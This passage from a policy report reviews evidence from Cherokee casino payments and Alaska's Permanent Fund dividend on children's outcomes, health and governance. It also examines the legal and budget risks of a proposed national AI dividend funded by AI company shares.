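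They also ran the analysis with false treatments, for example by pretending that the payments had started earlier or that the neighbors had received them. If Cherokee children had already been improving faster than others, these tests should have shown effects. Nearly all showed none, although neuroticism differed slightly in one test and agreeableness in another.

Changes at home may explain the gains. Parents supervised their children more, argued with them less and got on better with each other. They were also less likely to seek mental health treatment, which could mean they felt better or were avoiding care. Parents were no more likely to marry or split up, so the improvement happened mostly within existing families.

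### The children at 25 and 30

The drop in alcohol and cannabis problems among the young adults appeared in interviews at around age 21. At that age, Cherokee participants had about a third lower odds of any psychiatric disorder, according to Gibson and colleagues' summary of *Association of Family Income Supplements in Adolescence* (Costello, Erkanli and colleagues, 2010). Disorders unrelated to alcohol or cannabis were no less common.

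*Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) covers the same participants at ages 25 and 30. The researchers reached 1,266 of the 1,381 still alive. The table compares people whose families had received payments with those whose families had not. The relative risk adjusts for each person's circumstances before the casino opened, and a value below 1 means the paid group did better than expected.

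| Problem | Average, paid | Average, not paid | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.58 | 1.94 | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.44) |
| Depression symptoms | 0.76 | 1.57 | 0.51 (0.42 to 0.62) |
| Cannabis symptoms | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 (0.27 to 0.82) |
| Alcohol symptoms | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.97 (0.52 to 1.81) |
| Poor physical health | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.66 (0.55 to 0.80) |
| Money and work problems | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.89) |
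| Risky or illegal behavior | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.72) |
| Social problems | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.21) |

The first four rows show symptom counts, and the last four show scores on a scale where higher is worse. By those scores, the Cherokee adults had worse health, more money problems and more risky behavior than their neighbors. The benefit for these three outcomes appears only after adjustment, because the Cherokee adults had been much poorer and heavier than their neighbors as children. The adjustment is reasonable, but the three results depend on getting it right. The anxiety and depression results are stronger because the Cherokee adults had fewer symptoms even before adjustment.

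Copeland and colleagues consider other explanations. The tribe spent about half of its casino proceeds on the community, including health care, education and housing. Participants also received their own payments as adults. And the casino may have protected the tribe from the economic decline that hurt nearby Appalachian towns.

They reply that people did better if their families had received more money during their childhood. Each extra year of payments before age 18 was associated with 22 percent fewer anxiety symptoms, and people with two Cherokee parents at home, and so two payments, did better than those with one. This answers the point about adult payments well, because every Cherokee participant received those. It is less convincing on tribal services, because children with more years of payments also had more years of better clinics and schools. The comparison by number of Cherokee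 parents is stronger evidence on that point, but children with two Cherokee parents at home also had the advantage of two parents, which may itself have helped them.

These calculations count the non-Cherokee neighbors as having zero years of payments, so part of the pattern may reflect the difference between Cherokee people and their neighbors. Comparing only the Cherokee age groups with one another would avoid this, but each group has only about 90 to 120 people.

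The benefits also changed with age. Behavior improved in childhood, and alcohol and cannabis problems fell at around 21. By 30, anxiety and depression were lower, but the effect on alcohol had disappeared. Copeland and colleagues think this makes sense because people face different difficulties at each stage of life. That may be true, but the explanation would fit almost any pattern of results, so it does little to rule out chance.

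### The recipients' own children

By the 2000s, girls who had grown up with the payments were having children themselves. *Family cash transfers in childhood and birthing persons and birth outcomes* (Bustos, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,805 births in three counties around the reservation, 1,647 of them to American Indian mothers. For each extra year of payments in her own childhood, a mother was 0.15 years older when she gave birth, so ten years of payments would delay a birth by about a year and a half. Teenage births seemed to become less common, but the change was within the range of chance. Preterm births and smoking during pregnancy did not change.

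Mothers with more years of payments also had a lower body mass index before pregnancy, by 0.42 points per year. Over ten years that would be more than 4 points, or about 25 pounds for a woman of average height. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it conflicts with the earlier finding that poor Cherokee teenagers gained weight.

Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, studied the third-grade test scores of about 4,300 children, including 740 American Indian children. When a mother had ten more years of payments during her own childhood, her child scored 0.25 standard deviations higher in math and 0.28 higher in reading than expected from the trend among other local families. Bruckner and colleagues equate this to an extra half year of learning.

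The payments seem to have slowed a decline in scores rather than raised them. In math, ten more years were associated with a fall of 0.41 standard deviations among the neighbors' children and 0.16 among American Indian children.

Part of that decline comes from who is in the sample. A woman who was 5 when the payments began could have a child in third grade by 2017 only if she gave birth as a teenager or soon after. So the mothers with the most years of payments had given birth unusually young, as had their neighbors of the same age. After Bruckner and colleagues adjusted for the mother's age, education, marriage and smoking, the benefit shrank by about a fifth but remained significant. Some of that fifth may be a real effect of the money, since the payments could have helped women stay in school longer.

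### Birth weight, obesity and schooling in Alaska

Nearly every Alaskan family gets the dividend, so researchers usually have to compare families who received different amounts. In the birth weight study that Gibson and colleagues review, an extra $1,000 of income raised a baby's weight by 17.7 grams, or about half a percent of a typical baby's weight, apparently because pregnancies lasted longer. The share of babies with low birth weight was 0.7 percentage points lower, which matters more because those babies face the greatest risks. Mothers started prenatal care about two days earlier but did not make more visits.

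Health gains from a cash payment may fade if the payment does not keep up with prices. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, a cash benefit for low-income pregnant women was at first associated with better birth outcomes. Many of those gains had disappeared after 20 years without an increase in the payment, according to *Birth and Early Childhood Outcomes*.

Mouhcine Guettabi and co-authors used Alaska's application rules to study obesity. In Scientific American's *Can a Universal Basic Income Reduce Childhood Obesity?*, Guettabi explained that a baby born on December 31 can qualify for a dividend that a baby born the next day cannot. By age three, the older child has received one more payment. Parents have little control over whether their baby is born just before or just after midnight, so the two children's families should otherwise be similar.

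The study covered children born from 2009 to 2011. An extra $1,000 lowered the chance of obesity at age three by 4.5 percentage points, or more than a fifth. The effect appeared only in families earning between $25,000 and $75,000. There may be a reason for this, but when only the middle of three income groups shows an effect, chance is a serious possibility. The effect also seems large for a single extra check.

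The researchers estimated that preventing 500 cases of obesity would save between $2.3 million and $10.3 million in health care costs, according to ISER's *Associate professor of economics Dr Mouhcine Guetabbi published in Scientific American* (2019). The higher figure assumes that none of the 500 children becomes obese before 18. ISER also gives the savings as $210 to $920 per child, which matches the total only if it is divided among about 11,000 children, roughly a year's births in Alaska. Paying each of them $1,000 would cost about $11 million, slightly more than even the higher estimate of the savings.

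High school completion did not change. *The Impacts of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Lerner, 2019) compared Alaska from 1977 to 1991 with a weighted average of other states, more than half of it Delaware, on the share of people aged 18 to 24 who had a high school credential. In 95 percent of the placebo tests on other states, the gap was at least as large as Alaska's.

The test was too weak to rule out a useful effect. If one Alaskan teenager in seven were poor and the dividend raised completion among them by 10 percentage points, the statewide rate would rise by 1.4 points. That is less than the typical error of about 2 points between the synthetic versions of other states and their real rates, even before 1982. The survey data also did not separate young people who grew up in Alaska from those who had just moved there, and thousands of workers had moved in and out of the state with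 the pipeline. Alaska's completion rate had already jumped from 74 to 84 percent between 1977 and 1981, before anyone received a dividend.

### Deaths among older people

Akee and Simeonova, in *Economic Development, Unearned Income and Mortality*, studied many tribes at once. They used records from 1999 to 2018 for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people who are disabled or at least 65. Their sample included every Native American in the records who lived on or near a reservation in 1999, and the people living there who were in a one-fifth sample of everyone else. They compared yearly death rates before and after a casino opened with rates in places where none had opened.

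About two-thirds of the records from places with casinos came from areas where the tribe had also applied to make cash payments. This let Akee and Simeonova estimate the effect of the payments separately from the effect of the casino.

After a casino opened, Native American men were 7.4 percent less likely to die in a given year, a weakly significant result. Women's death rates did not clearly change. Where the tribe also had a payment plan, the death rate among Native American women was a further 9 percent lower, a statistically stronger result. Akee and Simeonova suggest that men benefited from jobs and women from cash. They found no clear effect among disabled people under 65.

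They translate the 9 percent cut in the risk of death into about five weeks of extra life, apparently by taking 9 percent of a single year. A lasting cut of that size would normally add many months to the life of someone in their late sixties.

The effects of jobs and cash cannot be fully separated. A tribe that applies to pay its members probably has a more profitable casino than one that does not, so it can also afford better clinics and hire more people. The data do not include the size of any payment or whether a tribe that applied went on to pay. Death rates also fell by about 2 percent among all residents of the areas with payment plans, although nearly 99 percent of the people in the sample were not Native American and would not have received anything. Akee and Simeonova see this as a sign that payments help the neighbors too, but the drop could equally be due to richer casinos and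 stronger local economies in those areas.

Two other problems would make any real benefit of the payments look smaller than it was. Medicare often records Native Americans under another race, and many of those it records correctly do not belong to the local tribe.

### How far to trust the Cherokee results

Except for the Medicare study, nearly all the strong evidence on tribal payments comes from the Eastern Band. Anything else that happened to the tribe after 1996 happened to all 350 children in the original study, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the payments. To separate them, researchers would need a second tribe with similar records from before its payments began, rather than interviews with more Cherokee children.

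Researchers have also tested many outcomes. Even if the payments had no effect, an average of one in 20 unrelated outcomes would pass the usual test of significance by chance. Dividing the children by income or earlier scores creates more chances for a false positive. Chance could plausibly explain some of the isolated results, such as the drop in drug dealing. It cannot easily explain the adult results, where six of eight outcomes improved and most of the intervals are far from 1. For those results, a hidden difference between Cherokee people and their neighbors is a more serious concern.

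The income experiments of the 1970s avoid that worry because they assigned payments at random. Their results support the Cherokee findings on school more than those on health. In rural North Carolina, younger children in families that received money missed about 30 percent fewer school days and got better test scores, while children in a better-off part of Iowa showed no change. Teenagers in Seattle and Denver whose families received money were 11 percent more likely to finish high school. But Gibson and colleagues report little effect on physical health in most of the experiments, and small, inconsistent effects on psychological well-being.

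Swedish lottery winnings are also random, and a large study of them found no improvement in children's health or schooling. Akee and colleagues respond that a lottery prize is a single event, whereas the Cherokee families expected their payments to continue. Swedish children also have good health care and schools whatever their parents earn, so extra money can do less for them. In this respect, the United States as a whole is more like North Carolina than Sweden, although many American families are much better off than the Cherokee families were.

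Someone designing an AI dividend can reasonably expect it to help some poor children stay in school and out of trouble, but to do much less for everyone else. The $3,500 that improved Cherokee children's behavior would be worth about $7,000 today. For a family of four, a dividend of $1,029 per person would add 14 percent to a $30,000 income but only 4 percent to a $100,000 income. If the government held the children's shares in trust, the poorer family's income would rise by only 7 percent while the children were growing up, less than half the increase the Cherokee families received.

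## Protecting the payment from the state budget

A dividend helps a poor family only if the government keeps paying it. Alaska has paid less than its own formula requires every year since 2016. Based on figures from Keithley (2026) in *The Friday column*, a newsletter that campaigns for the full dividend, the 2026 payment fell about $2,700 per person short of the formula. That comes to about $1.6 billion for 600,000 people.

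### From the income tax repeal to the 2016 veto

In 1980, the year of the first dividend law, legislators repealed Alaska's personal income tax. Oil paid for most of the state's spending, and Alaska had no statewide sales tax, so most residents paid the state very little directly. A commentary in The Alaska Current (2026) argues that wealthy Alaskans gained far more from the repeal than anyone has gained from the dividend. At an average tax rate of 10 percent, for example, a household earning $400,000 would save $40,000 a year, while a $1,000 dividend gives a family of four $4,000.

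The repeal left the budget dependent on the price of oil. After oil fell to about $10 a barrel in the late 1990s, legislators asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. In September 1999, about 83 percent voted no. The vote was advisory, but elected officials did not spend the earnings on government for almost two decades, and rising oil prices made that easier.

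The price of oil then fell from more than $100 a barrel in 2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. The state had a budget gap of about $3 billion, according to *New ISER report analyzes effect of Alaska fiscal options* (Saport, 2017). Legislators still approved the full formula amount for dividends in 2016, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker cut it to $695.65 million with a line-item veto, which lets the governor reduce individual sums in a budget bill. Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

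The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called this "by far" the hardest decision he had made as governor and said it was necessary to secure future dividends. Legislators met that July but did not vote on overriding him. An override would have required three-quarters of them.

### *Wielechowski v. State*

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued to undo the veto. They argued that the law required the state to transfer the formula amount automatically, so there was no yearly spending decision for a governor to veto.

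The dividend was hard to protect because Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue, which means reserving it in advance for one purpose. The constitution's drafters considered this "a fiscal evil" and wanted legislators and the governor to weigh every program against the others each year. The 1976 amendment that created the permanent fund made an exception so that the state could put a share of its oil royalties into the fund every year. The Alaska Supreme Court's August 2017 decision in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* depended on whether the exception also covered money paid out of the fund.

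Wielechowski relied on the amendment's last sentence, which sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law." He reasoned that the dividend formula is a law, so it could send some of the income to residents instead.

The justices read the phrase more narrowly. In their reading, it let legislators keep the income in a different account, as they had done since 1982, but not commit it in advance. The amendment itself dedicated only the royalty share. If Wielechowski were right, legislators could have reserved any amount of fund income for any purpose, for as long as they liked. The justices thought someone in 1976 would have mentioned such a large change, but they found almost no discussion of it in the legislative record, the ballot summary or the newspapers.

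One document did mention a dividend. Two House committee chairs wrote in 1976 that the wording would give future legislatures "maximum flexibility", from adding to the principal to paying residents. This supports Wielechowski's view that a dividend was always a possible use of the money. It is weaker support for an automatic dividend, because the same flexibility would let legislatures change their decision from year to year.

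The Alaska Supreme Court therefore concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The formula sets how much the state should pay, but the legislature must appropriate the money each year, and the governor can reduce the appropriation.

The payment had always been less safe than it looked. Legislators had passed an appropriation for it every year since 1982, apparently because they were unsure whether an automatic transfer was constitutional. In 1980 the state's attorney general thought it probably was, but warned that judges might disagree. Nobody needed to settle the question for more than 30 years, because every government paid the formula amount.

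### One source of money for schools and dividends

Until 2018 the state paid for public services mainly from oil revenue and savings. Since then, services and dividends have shared the fund's yearly draw, which now supplies more than 60 percent of the money legislators can spend as they choose, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund*. Adding $100 to each person's dividend leaves about $60 million less for schools, police and health care.

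The table compares the approximate formula amount with what the state paid. Payments in 2022, 2024 and 2026 include energy relief.

| Year | Formula amount | Amount paid | Share of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,050 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2019 | $3,000 | $1,606 | 54% |
| 2020 | $3,000 | $992 | 33% |
| 2022 | $4,200 | $3,284 | 78% |
| 2023 | $3,500 | $1,312 | 37% |
| 2024 | $3,400 | $1,702 | 50% |
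| 2025 | $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | $3,900 | $1,200 | 31% |

The state came closest to following the formula in 2022, when oil was expensive and legislators faced an election. Without the formula, the dividend can triple and then fall by more than half the next year, depending on oil prices and budget negotiations.

Public services, including schools, lost money along with dividends because the state never replaced its lost oil revenue. From 2016 to 2026, yearly spending on dividends fell by about $1 billion after inflation, and spending on running the state government fell by $1.6 billion, according to slides from the University of Alaska's ISER (2026). Brooks (2026) reported in *Raising oil, corporate taxes is least-painful option for reducing Alaska deficits* that legislators passed no significant new taxes over roughly the same period.

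Because Alaska has no broad tax, an influx of workers can also strain its budget. Brett Watson, the lead economist on a 2026 ISER study, imagined a technology company moving 100,000 employees to the state. Most governments would welcome them as taxpayers, but Alaska would have to pay 100,000 more dividends, educate the workers' children and maintain more roads without collecting any more revenue from those workers. Watson said this would be "absolutely catastrophic" for the state budget.

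### Who pays when the dividend is cut

If every Alaskan received $1,000 less, a family of four would lose $4,000. That is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but only 1 percent of a $400,000 income. A flat 3 percent income tax would take $1,200 from the first family and $12,000 from the second. Matthew Berman, another ISER economist, has called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed", meaning that it takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich.

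*Economic Impacts of Alaska Fiscal Options 2026* (Watson, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing the state's deficit by the same amount. According to the institute's summary, *Alaska's Fiscal Options* (2026), the governor's office paid for the study but did not influence its conclusions. The table gives some of the estimated short-run losses per $100 million of deficit reduction.

| Option | Jobs lost | Income lost |
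|---|---|---|
| Broad spending cut | 1,076 | $112 million |
| Smaller dividend | 375 | $111 million |
| Flat income tax | 309 | $100 million |
| Progressive income tax | 291 | $102 million |
| Sales tax with many exclusions | 290 | $92 million |
| Higher oil taxes | 44 | $4 million |

Income here means wages and dividends minus payments to the government, so most of the $111 million is the missing dividends. Cutting the dividend costs only a little more in total than an income tax. The two policies differ more in who bears the cost, since lower-income Alaskans lose most from a dividend cut and a progressive income tax falls most heavily on people with high incomes. ITEP, a tax research institute in Washington, found in 2017 that most Alaskan households would lose less from a graduated income tax than from a dividend cut.

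Some of these estimates probably make taxes look better than they are. The model assumes that nobody works less because of an income tax and that oil companies don't cut investment when their taxes rise. It also leaves out the value of public services to the people who use them. A poor family with three children in school might prefer a smaller dividend to a worse school, even though the dividend cut takes a larger share of its income.

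Outsiders would pay part of most taxes. Alaskans would bear only about 73 percent of a sales tax with many exclusions, because tourists and seasonal workers would pay some of it. Alaskans would bear about 86 percent of a dividend cut, by Keithley's calculation from the study's data. The other 14 percent is federal income tax that people would have owed on their dividends.

A dividend cut is politically easier than a new tax, because legislators can cut the dividend just by appropriating less money for it. To create a tax, they have to pass a bill specifying who will pay, which the governor can veto.

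The loss is probably greatest in Alaska Native villages, where paid jobs are scarce and food and fuel are expensive. In *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018), Berman estimated that about 22 percent of rural Alaska Natives were poor with the dividend and about 28 percent would have been poor without it. The dividend helped children and older people most. Its effect on poverty had been shrinking even before the 2016 veto, partly because prices rose faster than the payment. The exact figures are uncertain because census surveys record dividend income poorly and Berman had to correct for this.

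### The account that could run dry

The permanent fund has a protected principal and an earnings reserve. The yearly draw can come only from the reserve, which legislators can spend by a simple majority.

Suppose the reserve holds $10 billion, the draw is $4 billion a year and a long slump cuts the fund's realized income to $1 billion a year. The reserve would shrink by $3 billion a year. In the fourth year it would have $2 billion for a $4 billion draw, even though the rest of the fund might still be worth $60 billion or more. The managers could refill the reserve by selling investments that had gained value, but after a long slump they might have few of those left. The state would then lose up to a third of its flexible budget at once, and the dividend would be an obvious thing to cut.

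Legislators could also empty the reserve. The 5 percent limit on the draw is set only by statute, so a later law can authorize a larger one. Stopping the transfers that protect the principal against inflation would keep more money in the reserve, but the principal would slowly lose purchasing power. An AI-written article, Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026), reported that the state had made no such transfer for two years in a row.

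Merging the accounts would solve the first problem, because the state could draw on the whole fund. If the constitution also limited the draw to 5 percent, the merger would help with the second. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, plans to seek an amendment to the constitution's permanent fund clause, according to Keithley's *The fiscal amendment* (2026).

Keithley objects that a merger on its own would mainly protect government spending. The state now has to stop drawing when the reserve is empty. With a single account, it could keep spending through a slump by using money that voters put off limits in 1976. That is accurate, but the current rule protects the principal at the risk of a sudden budget crisis. A firm percentage limit on the draw seems a better way to protect the savings, if it is low enough for the fund to keep up with inflation.

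A merger would also leave the dividend unprotected unless the amendment protected it separately. In 2021, a group of legislators that Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead recommended working toward a dividend equal to half of each year's draw, as part of a package with new limits on state spending. In 2026, half the draw would have been $2 billion, or about $3,300 per person. The total would have been about $1.3 billion more than the state paid, and legislators would have had to cover the difference with taxes or cuts to services.

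In 2022 a House committee considered a version of Kreiss-Tomkins's earlier amendment that would have required legislators to fund the dividend under a formula set by ordinary law. This would have reversed the effect of *Wielechowski*, but a future legislature could still have passed a less generous formula. Writing the half share into the constitution would prevent that.

### The dividend after the 2026 election

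In January 2026 the outgoing governor, Republican Mike Dunleavy, proposed a seasonal sales tax as part of a plan to balance the budget. The Alaska Legislature's *Fiscal Planning Model* (2026) includes a scenario with a temporary sales tax of 4 percent in summer and 2 percent in winter. The scenario also raises the minimum tax on oil production from 4 to 6 percent for five years and abolishes the corporate income tax in 2031.

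The war with Iran then raised oil prices and brought the state extra revenue. Schools were due to receive $115 million of it, according to *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (Smith, 2026). Legislators kept the dividend at $1,000.

Alaska legislators have defended school funding more firmly than the dividend. In August 2025 they overrode Governor Dunleavy's veto of about $50 million for schools with 45 of 60 votes, the minimum the state constitution requires.

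Kreiss-Tomkins won the governor's race in November 2026 with 50.8 percent of the vote against three Republicans (Bickerton, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*, 2026). He has called himself the "pro-math" candidate. According to Keithley's *Does "Pro-Math" mean "Pro-Wealthy"?* (2026), he said in an August interview that he would seek more revenue from oil and include a broad tax in talks with legislators. He has also said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider deal.

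Amending the constitution will be difficult. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 House members and 14 of 20 senators, and then approval in a public vote. The bipartisan coalition that runs the Senate has shrunk to 11 members (Brooks, 2026, *Alaska Senate's coalition majority shrinks to bare minimum as three Republicans leave*). The House coalition kept control (Luchs, 2026, *The bipartisan governing coalition maintained control of the Alaska House of Representatives*). It had 21 members after the previous election, and candidates aligned with it appear to have gained four seats (Stone, 2026, *With narrow margins and come-from-behind wins, new faces are set to join*). If all of them join, it will have about 25 members. Both coalitions would need votes from outside, and Alaskans could approve an amendment no earlier than the November 2028 general election.

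### Whether recipients defend the payment

Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund in 1976, hoped that the dividend would help protect it. If every resident received a check, voters would have a reason to punish politicians who tried to spend the savings. Advocates of universal payments often similarly argue that a benefit for everyone attracts more defenders than one only for the poor.

Recipients did not manage to defend the dividend formula, which had no constitutional protection. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, and even then the state did not pay the full amount. The fund's principal has survived for 50 years, and the 1999 vote showed how strongly Alaskans could react to a proposal to spend the earnings. But the principal has constitutional protection as well as popular support, so its survival doesn't show how much the dividend helped protect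 it. The formula is therefore a better test of whether recipients alone can defend a payment.

One reason may be that the same voters also want good schools and low taxes. In 2026 Representative Jubilee Underwood said in a voter guide that she supported a "meaningful and sustainable" dividend within existing revenues, and wanted to control spending before turning to new taxes. Keithley's *The Big Lie* (2026) criticizes this kind of answer for avoiding the choice the state faces. Candidates can promise to protect the dividend without saying what they would cut to pay for it.

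Abolishing the dividend seems much harder than shrinking it. In June 2026 former Governor Walker, who was running again, proposed ending the program with a final payment of $10,000 per person (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). This equals ten years of $1,000 dividends, but less than three years of the formula amount. Walker was not among the four candidates in November, although voters may have had other reasons for rejecting him. Alaska's experience suggests that universal payments create enough support to preserve a program, but not necessarily enough to keep the payments at their promised size.

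### The same weakness in the Sanders bill

The findings in the Sanders bill list Alaska's recent dividends as an example of people sharing in public wealth. Those dividends fell by 70 percent between 2022 and 2025, even though the permanent fund grew.

The U.S. Senate text repeats the arrangement that made this possible. Each year, 5 percent of the AI fund's value would be "authorized to be appropriated," which permits Congress to provide the money but requires a second law to release it. Congress would also decide how to divide the money between cash and services. In a year with a large deficit, legislators could put all $350 billion into existing health programs and pay no dividend, without breaking or amending the law.

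The AI fund's principal would also be less secure than Alaska's. A later Congress could use an ordinary vote to repeal the bill's ban on forced share sales, but Alaska's legislators cannot remove the protection on their fund's principal that way.

Congress could fix the appropriation problem without a constitutional amendment. The U.S. Constitution also says that money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, but Congress can pass one that lasts indefinitely. That is why Social Security benefits go out every month without a yearly vote. Under the bill's current wording, the dividend disappears if Congress does nothing. If the bill instead permanently appropriated a fixed share of the payout for dividends, Congress would have to pass a new law to stop them, and the president could veto it.

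### Stronger legal protection

A permanent appropriation makes a payment harder to cut, but a determined majority can still repeal it. Constitutional protection is stronger because an amendment to the U.S. Constitution needs approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 states. These requirements also make the protection very hard to adopt and to correct.

Alaska's formula shows why a formula might need to be corrected. Based on Keithley's figures, the old formula would take an average of about $3.4 billion a year from 2028 through 2036, or roughly 70 percent of the draw. If voters had written it into the constitution in 1982, the state would now need large new taxes or deep cuts to pay the dividend. A fixed share of the draw would be safer than a formula based on a different measure of income, because the dividend and the money for services would rise and fall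 together.

A trust offers another kind of protection because trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if someone misuses it. The Sanders bill calls its AI fund a trust fund, but a federal trust fund is usually a government account whose terms Congress can change. An independent trust would own the shares itself, and its trustees would have a legal duty to pay residents.

Alaska's experience shows that a trust can protect assets from legislators, but that enforcing it can take years. In 1956 Congress granted the territory a million acres to hold in trust for mental health services. State legislators dissolved the trust in 1978 and began treating its land as ordinary state property. Beneficiaries sued, and in 1985 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated the trust. A settlement restored it in 1994, 16 years after it was dissolved, with $200 million and about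 a million acres, some of them replacement land. An AI company that donated shares could put them in a trust from the start, though Congress could still tax the trust's income.

The government could also give each person an account containing shares in the fund. These accounts would probably have the stronger protection given to private property, and they would make a cut more visible because people would see their own balances fall.

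Ownership brings other problems. Someone short of money might sell their shares cheaply, and a rule against selling would make the account less useful in an emergency. People born later also need a share. When Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it created Native corporations and gave shares to Alaska Natives alive at the time. Children born afterward got shares only if a relative passed some on or the corporation's shareholders voted to issue more.

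A national AI fund could avoid this by taking shares back when people die and giving them to newborns. A $7 trillion fund would hold about $20,600 for each American. The United States has roughly 3.6 million births and 3.1 million deaths a year, so the returned shares would cover about 86 percent of the new accounts, and a small reduction in everyone's holdings would cover the rest. People could not leave their shares to their children, but they would receive the income for life without a yearly vote in Congress.

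## Governing the fund and the people who run it

Even if Congress could not easily cut an AI dividend, the payment would depend on the people who invest the fund and vote its shares. They could invest badly, favor their friends or use the companies for political ends. Supporters of dividends often hope that recipients will watch the managers, since everyone loses money when the fund is managed badly.

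### Whether recipients watch the whole government or only the check

A tribal member who expects $10,000 and receives $7,000 will want to know why, but might never notice that the tribe had overpaid for a road. Equal payments also leave officials with less money to hand out to their allies.

The opposite theory is that recipients watch the payment and little else. Someone who can pay for a private doctor has less reason to complain about the tribal clinic, so leaders learn it is safer to cut the clinic than the payment. Alaska does not fit this theory well, because its legislators have defended school funding more firmly than the dividend. Both theories can be partly right, since people might watch a casino's profits more closely once they receive a share and watch everything else less.

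### Casino closures during the pandemic

Crepelle, Mahdavi and Parker (2022), in *Effects of per capita payments on governance*, tested whether payments change what tribal leaders do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribes could decide when to close their casinos, regardless of state orders. Closing protected people's health but stopped the profits. If recipients press their leaders for cash, tribes that pay their members should have closed their casinos for less time.

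The researchers tracked 444 tribal casinos from February 20, 2020, to February 20, 2022, and counted the days each was closed. Every casino closed, for an average of 110 days. The researchers combined these counts with Malinovskaya's database, which identifies 129 tribes that had at some point paid members from gambling revenue. The table compares those tribes' casinos with the other tribes' casinos.

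| Average per casino | Tribe has paid members | Tribe has not |
|---|---|---|
| Days closed | 91 | 120 |
| Gaming machines | 977 | 495 |
| American Indian residents of the reservation | 1,524 | 6,347 |
| Income per American Indian resident | $22,985 | $15,404 |
| People per square kilometer in adjacent counties | 228 | 98 |

The gap of about 30 days could have other causes. For example, the paying tribes' casinos are about twice as large, so closing them costs more. Crepelle and colleagues used regressions to adjust for the number of gaming machines and nearby population density. Some versions also adjusted for the reservation's population and income, or compared only casinos in the same state. Missing data reduced the sample to between 210 and 226 casinos.

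In every version, the paying tribes closed their casinos for less time. The coefficients in the main results imply 24 to 27 percent fewer days closed, or 16 to 20 percent fewer when the comparison is within states. The paper's summary is that these casinos were open 17 to 29 percent longer, but the percentages apply to the days closed. If a casino would otherwise have closed for 120 days, a 24 percent cut gives it 29 more days of business, which is only about 5 percent more time open over the two years.

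The difference disappeared near high-income counties, where members may have had other ways to earn money. Tribes with large deposits of coal or oil kept their casinos closed about 50% longer than other tribes did, perhaps because they had another source of revenue.

The tribes had chosen whether to pay their members at least 13 years before the pandemic, so the virus did not influence that choice. But tribes that chose payments may already have cared more about income. Crepelle and colleagues calculated that a hidden difference between tribes could explain away the link between payments and closures only if it were more than three times as strongly related to both as casino size or reservation population is. A minor omission is therefore unlikely to explain the link, but a tribe's general attitude to business could be a major omission. The data also don't include the size of the payments,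 and some tribes on the list may have stopped paying before 2020.

The Ho-Chunk Nation in Wisconsin closed all six of its casinos in March 2020 and had to stop its per-capita payments. Its president came under intense pressure over the tribe's finances, and the casinos began reopening in May. This sequence fits the theory, but its Tomah casino was closed for more than 470 days in all, among the longest closures in the data.

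The study is fairly good evidence that payments push a government toward earning money. But it measures only one kind of decision and does not cover corruption, the quality of services or the number of people who caught Covid. A leader who reopened a casino early may have been responding properly to members who needed the income, or risking their health to keep making the payments.

### Voting by Cherokee parents and children

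If payments gave people a stake in government, recipients might also vote more. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) matched the families in the Great Smoky Mountains Study to public voting records.

The casino payments had no detectable effect on parents' turnout, based on a comparison of Cherokee parents and their neighbors before and after the payments began. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of more than about 2.5 percentage points.

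None of the children could vote before the payments started, so the researchers compared age groups, as they had in their work on behavior. They found no clear effect for the children as a whole. But among those from the poorer half of families, the youngest Cherokee group was 29 percentage points more likely to have voted at least once between 2002 and 2014 than expected from the comparison with older children and neighbors, and the middle group was 23 points more likely. These effects are very large, given that only 24 percent of people from the poorer families had ever voted, but they are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the youngest group runs from about 13 to 45 points.

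The later journal version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), attributes the result to skills and education that people acquire long before they can vote. If so, the payments helped poor children become voters for much the same reason they helped them finish school, and not because the children wanted to monitor how the casino was run.

The records cover only U.S. elections, and the Eastern Band chooses its leaders in separate elections in odd-numbered years. A parent who never voted for president might have voted in every tribal election, so the study cannot show whether recipients hold the government that pays them to account. Federal elections would decide who controlled a national AI dividend, so recipients would have a reason to vote in them that the Cherokee parents did not have.

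### The federal check on tribes

Tribes that pay their members must also get the Interior Department to approve their revenue allocation plans. The current rule, reprinted by FindLaw, requires each plan to divide casino profits into percentages that add up to 100 and to reserve "an adequate portion" for purposes such as tribal government. The Oneida Nation in Wisconsin, for example, once set aside about 46 percent of its net gaming revenue for payments to members.

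The Bureau of Indian Affairs proposed limiting payments to 50 percent of a tribe's profits. After eight objections, it dropped the limit and decided to judge each plan separately, as it explained in the Federal Register (2000). Another commenter called the approval process insulting and paternalistic, and the bureau replied that Congress had left it no choice. Officials have 60 days to decide on a plan. If they miss the deadline, the tribe can appeal but cannot start making payments.

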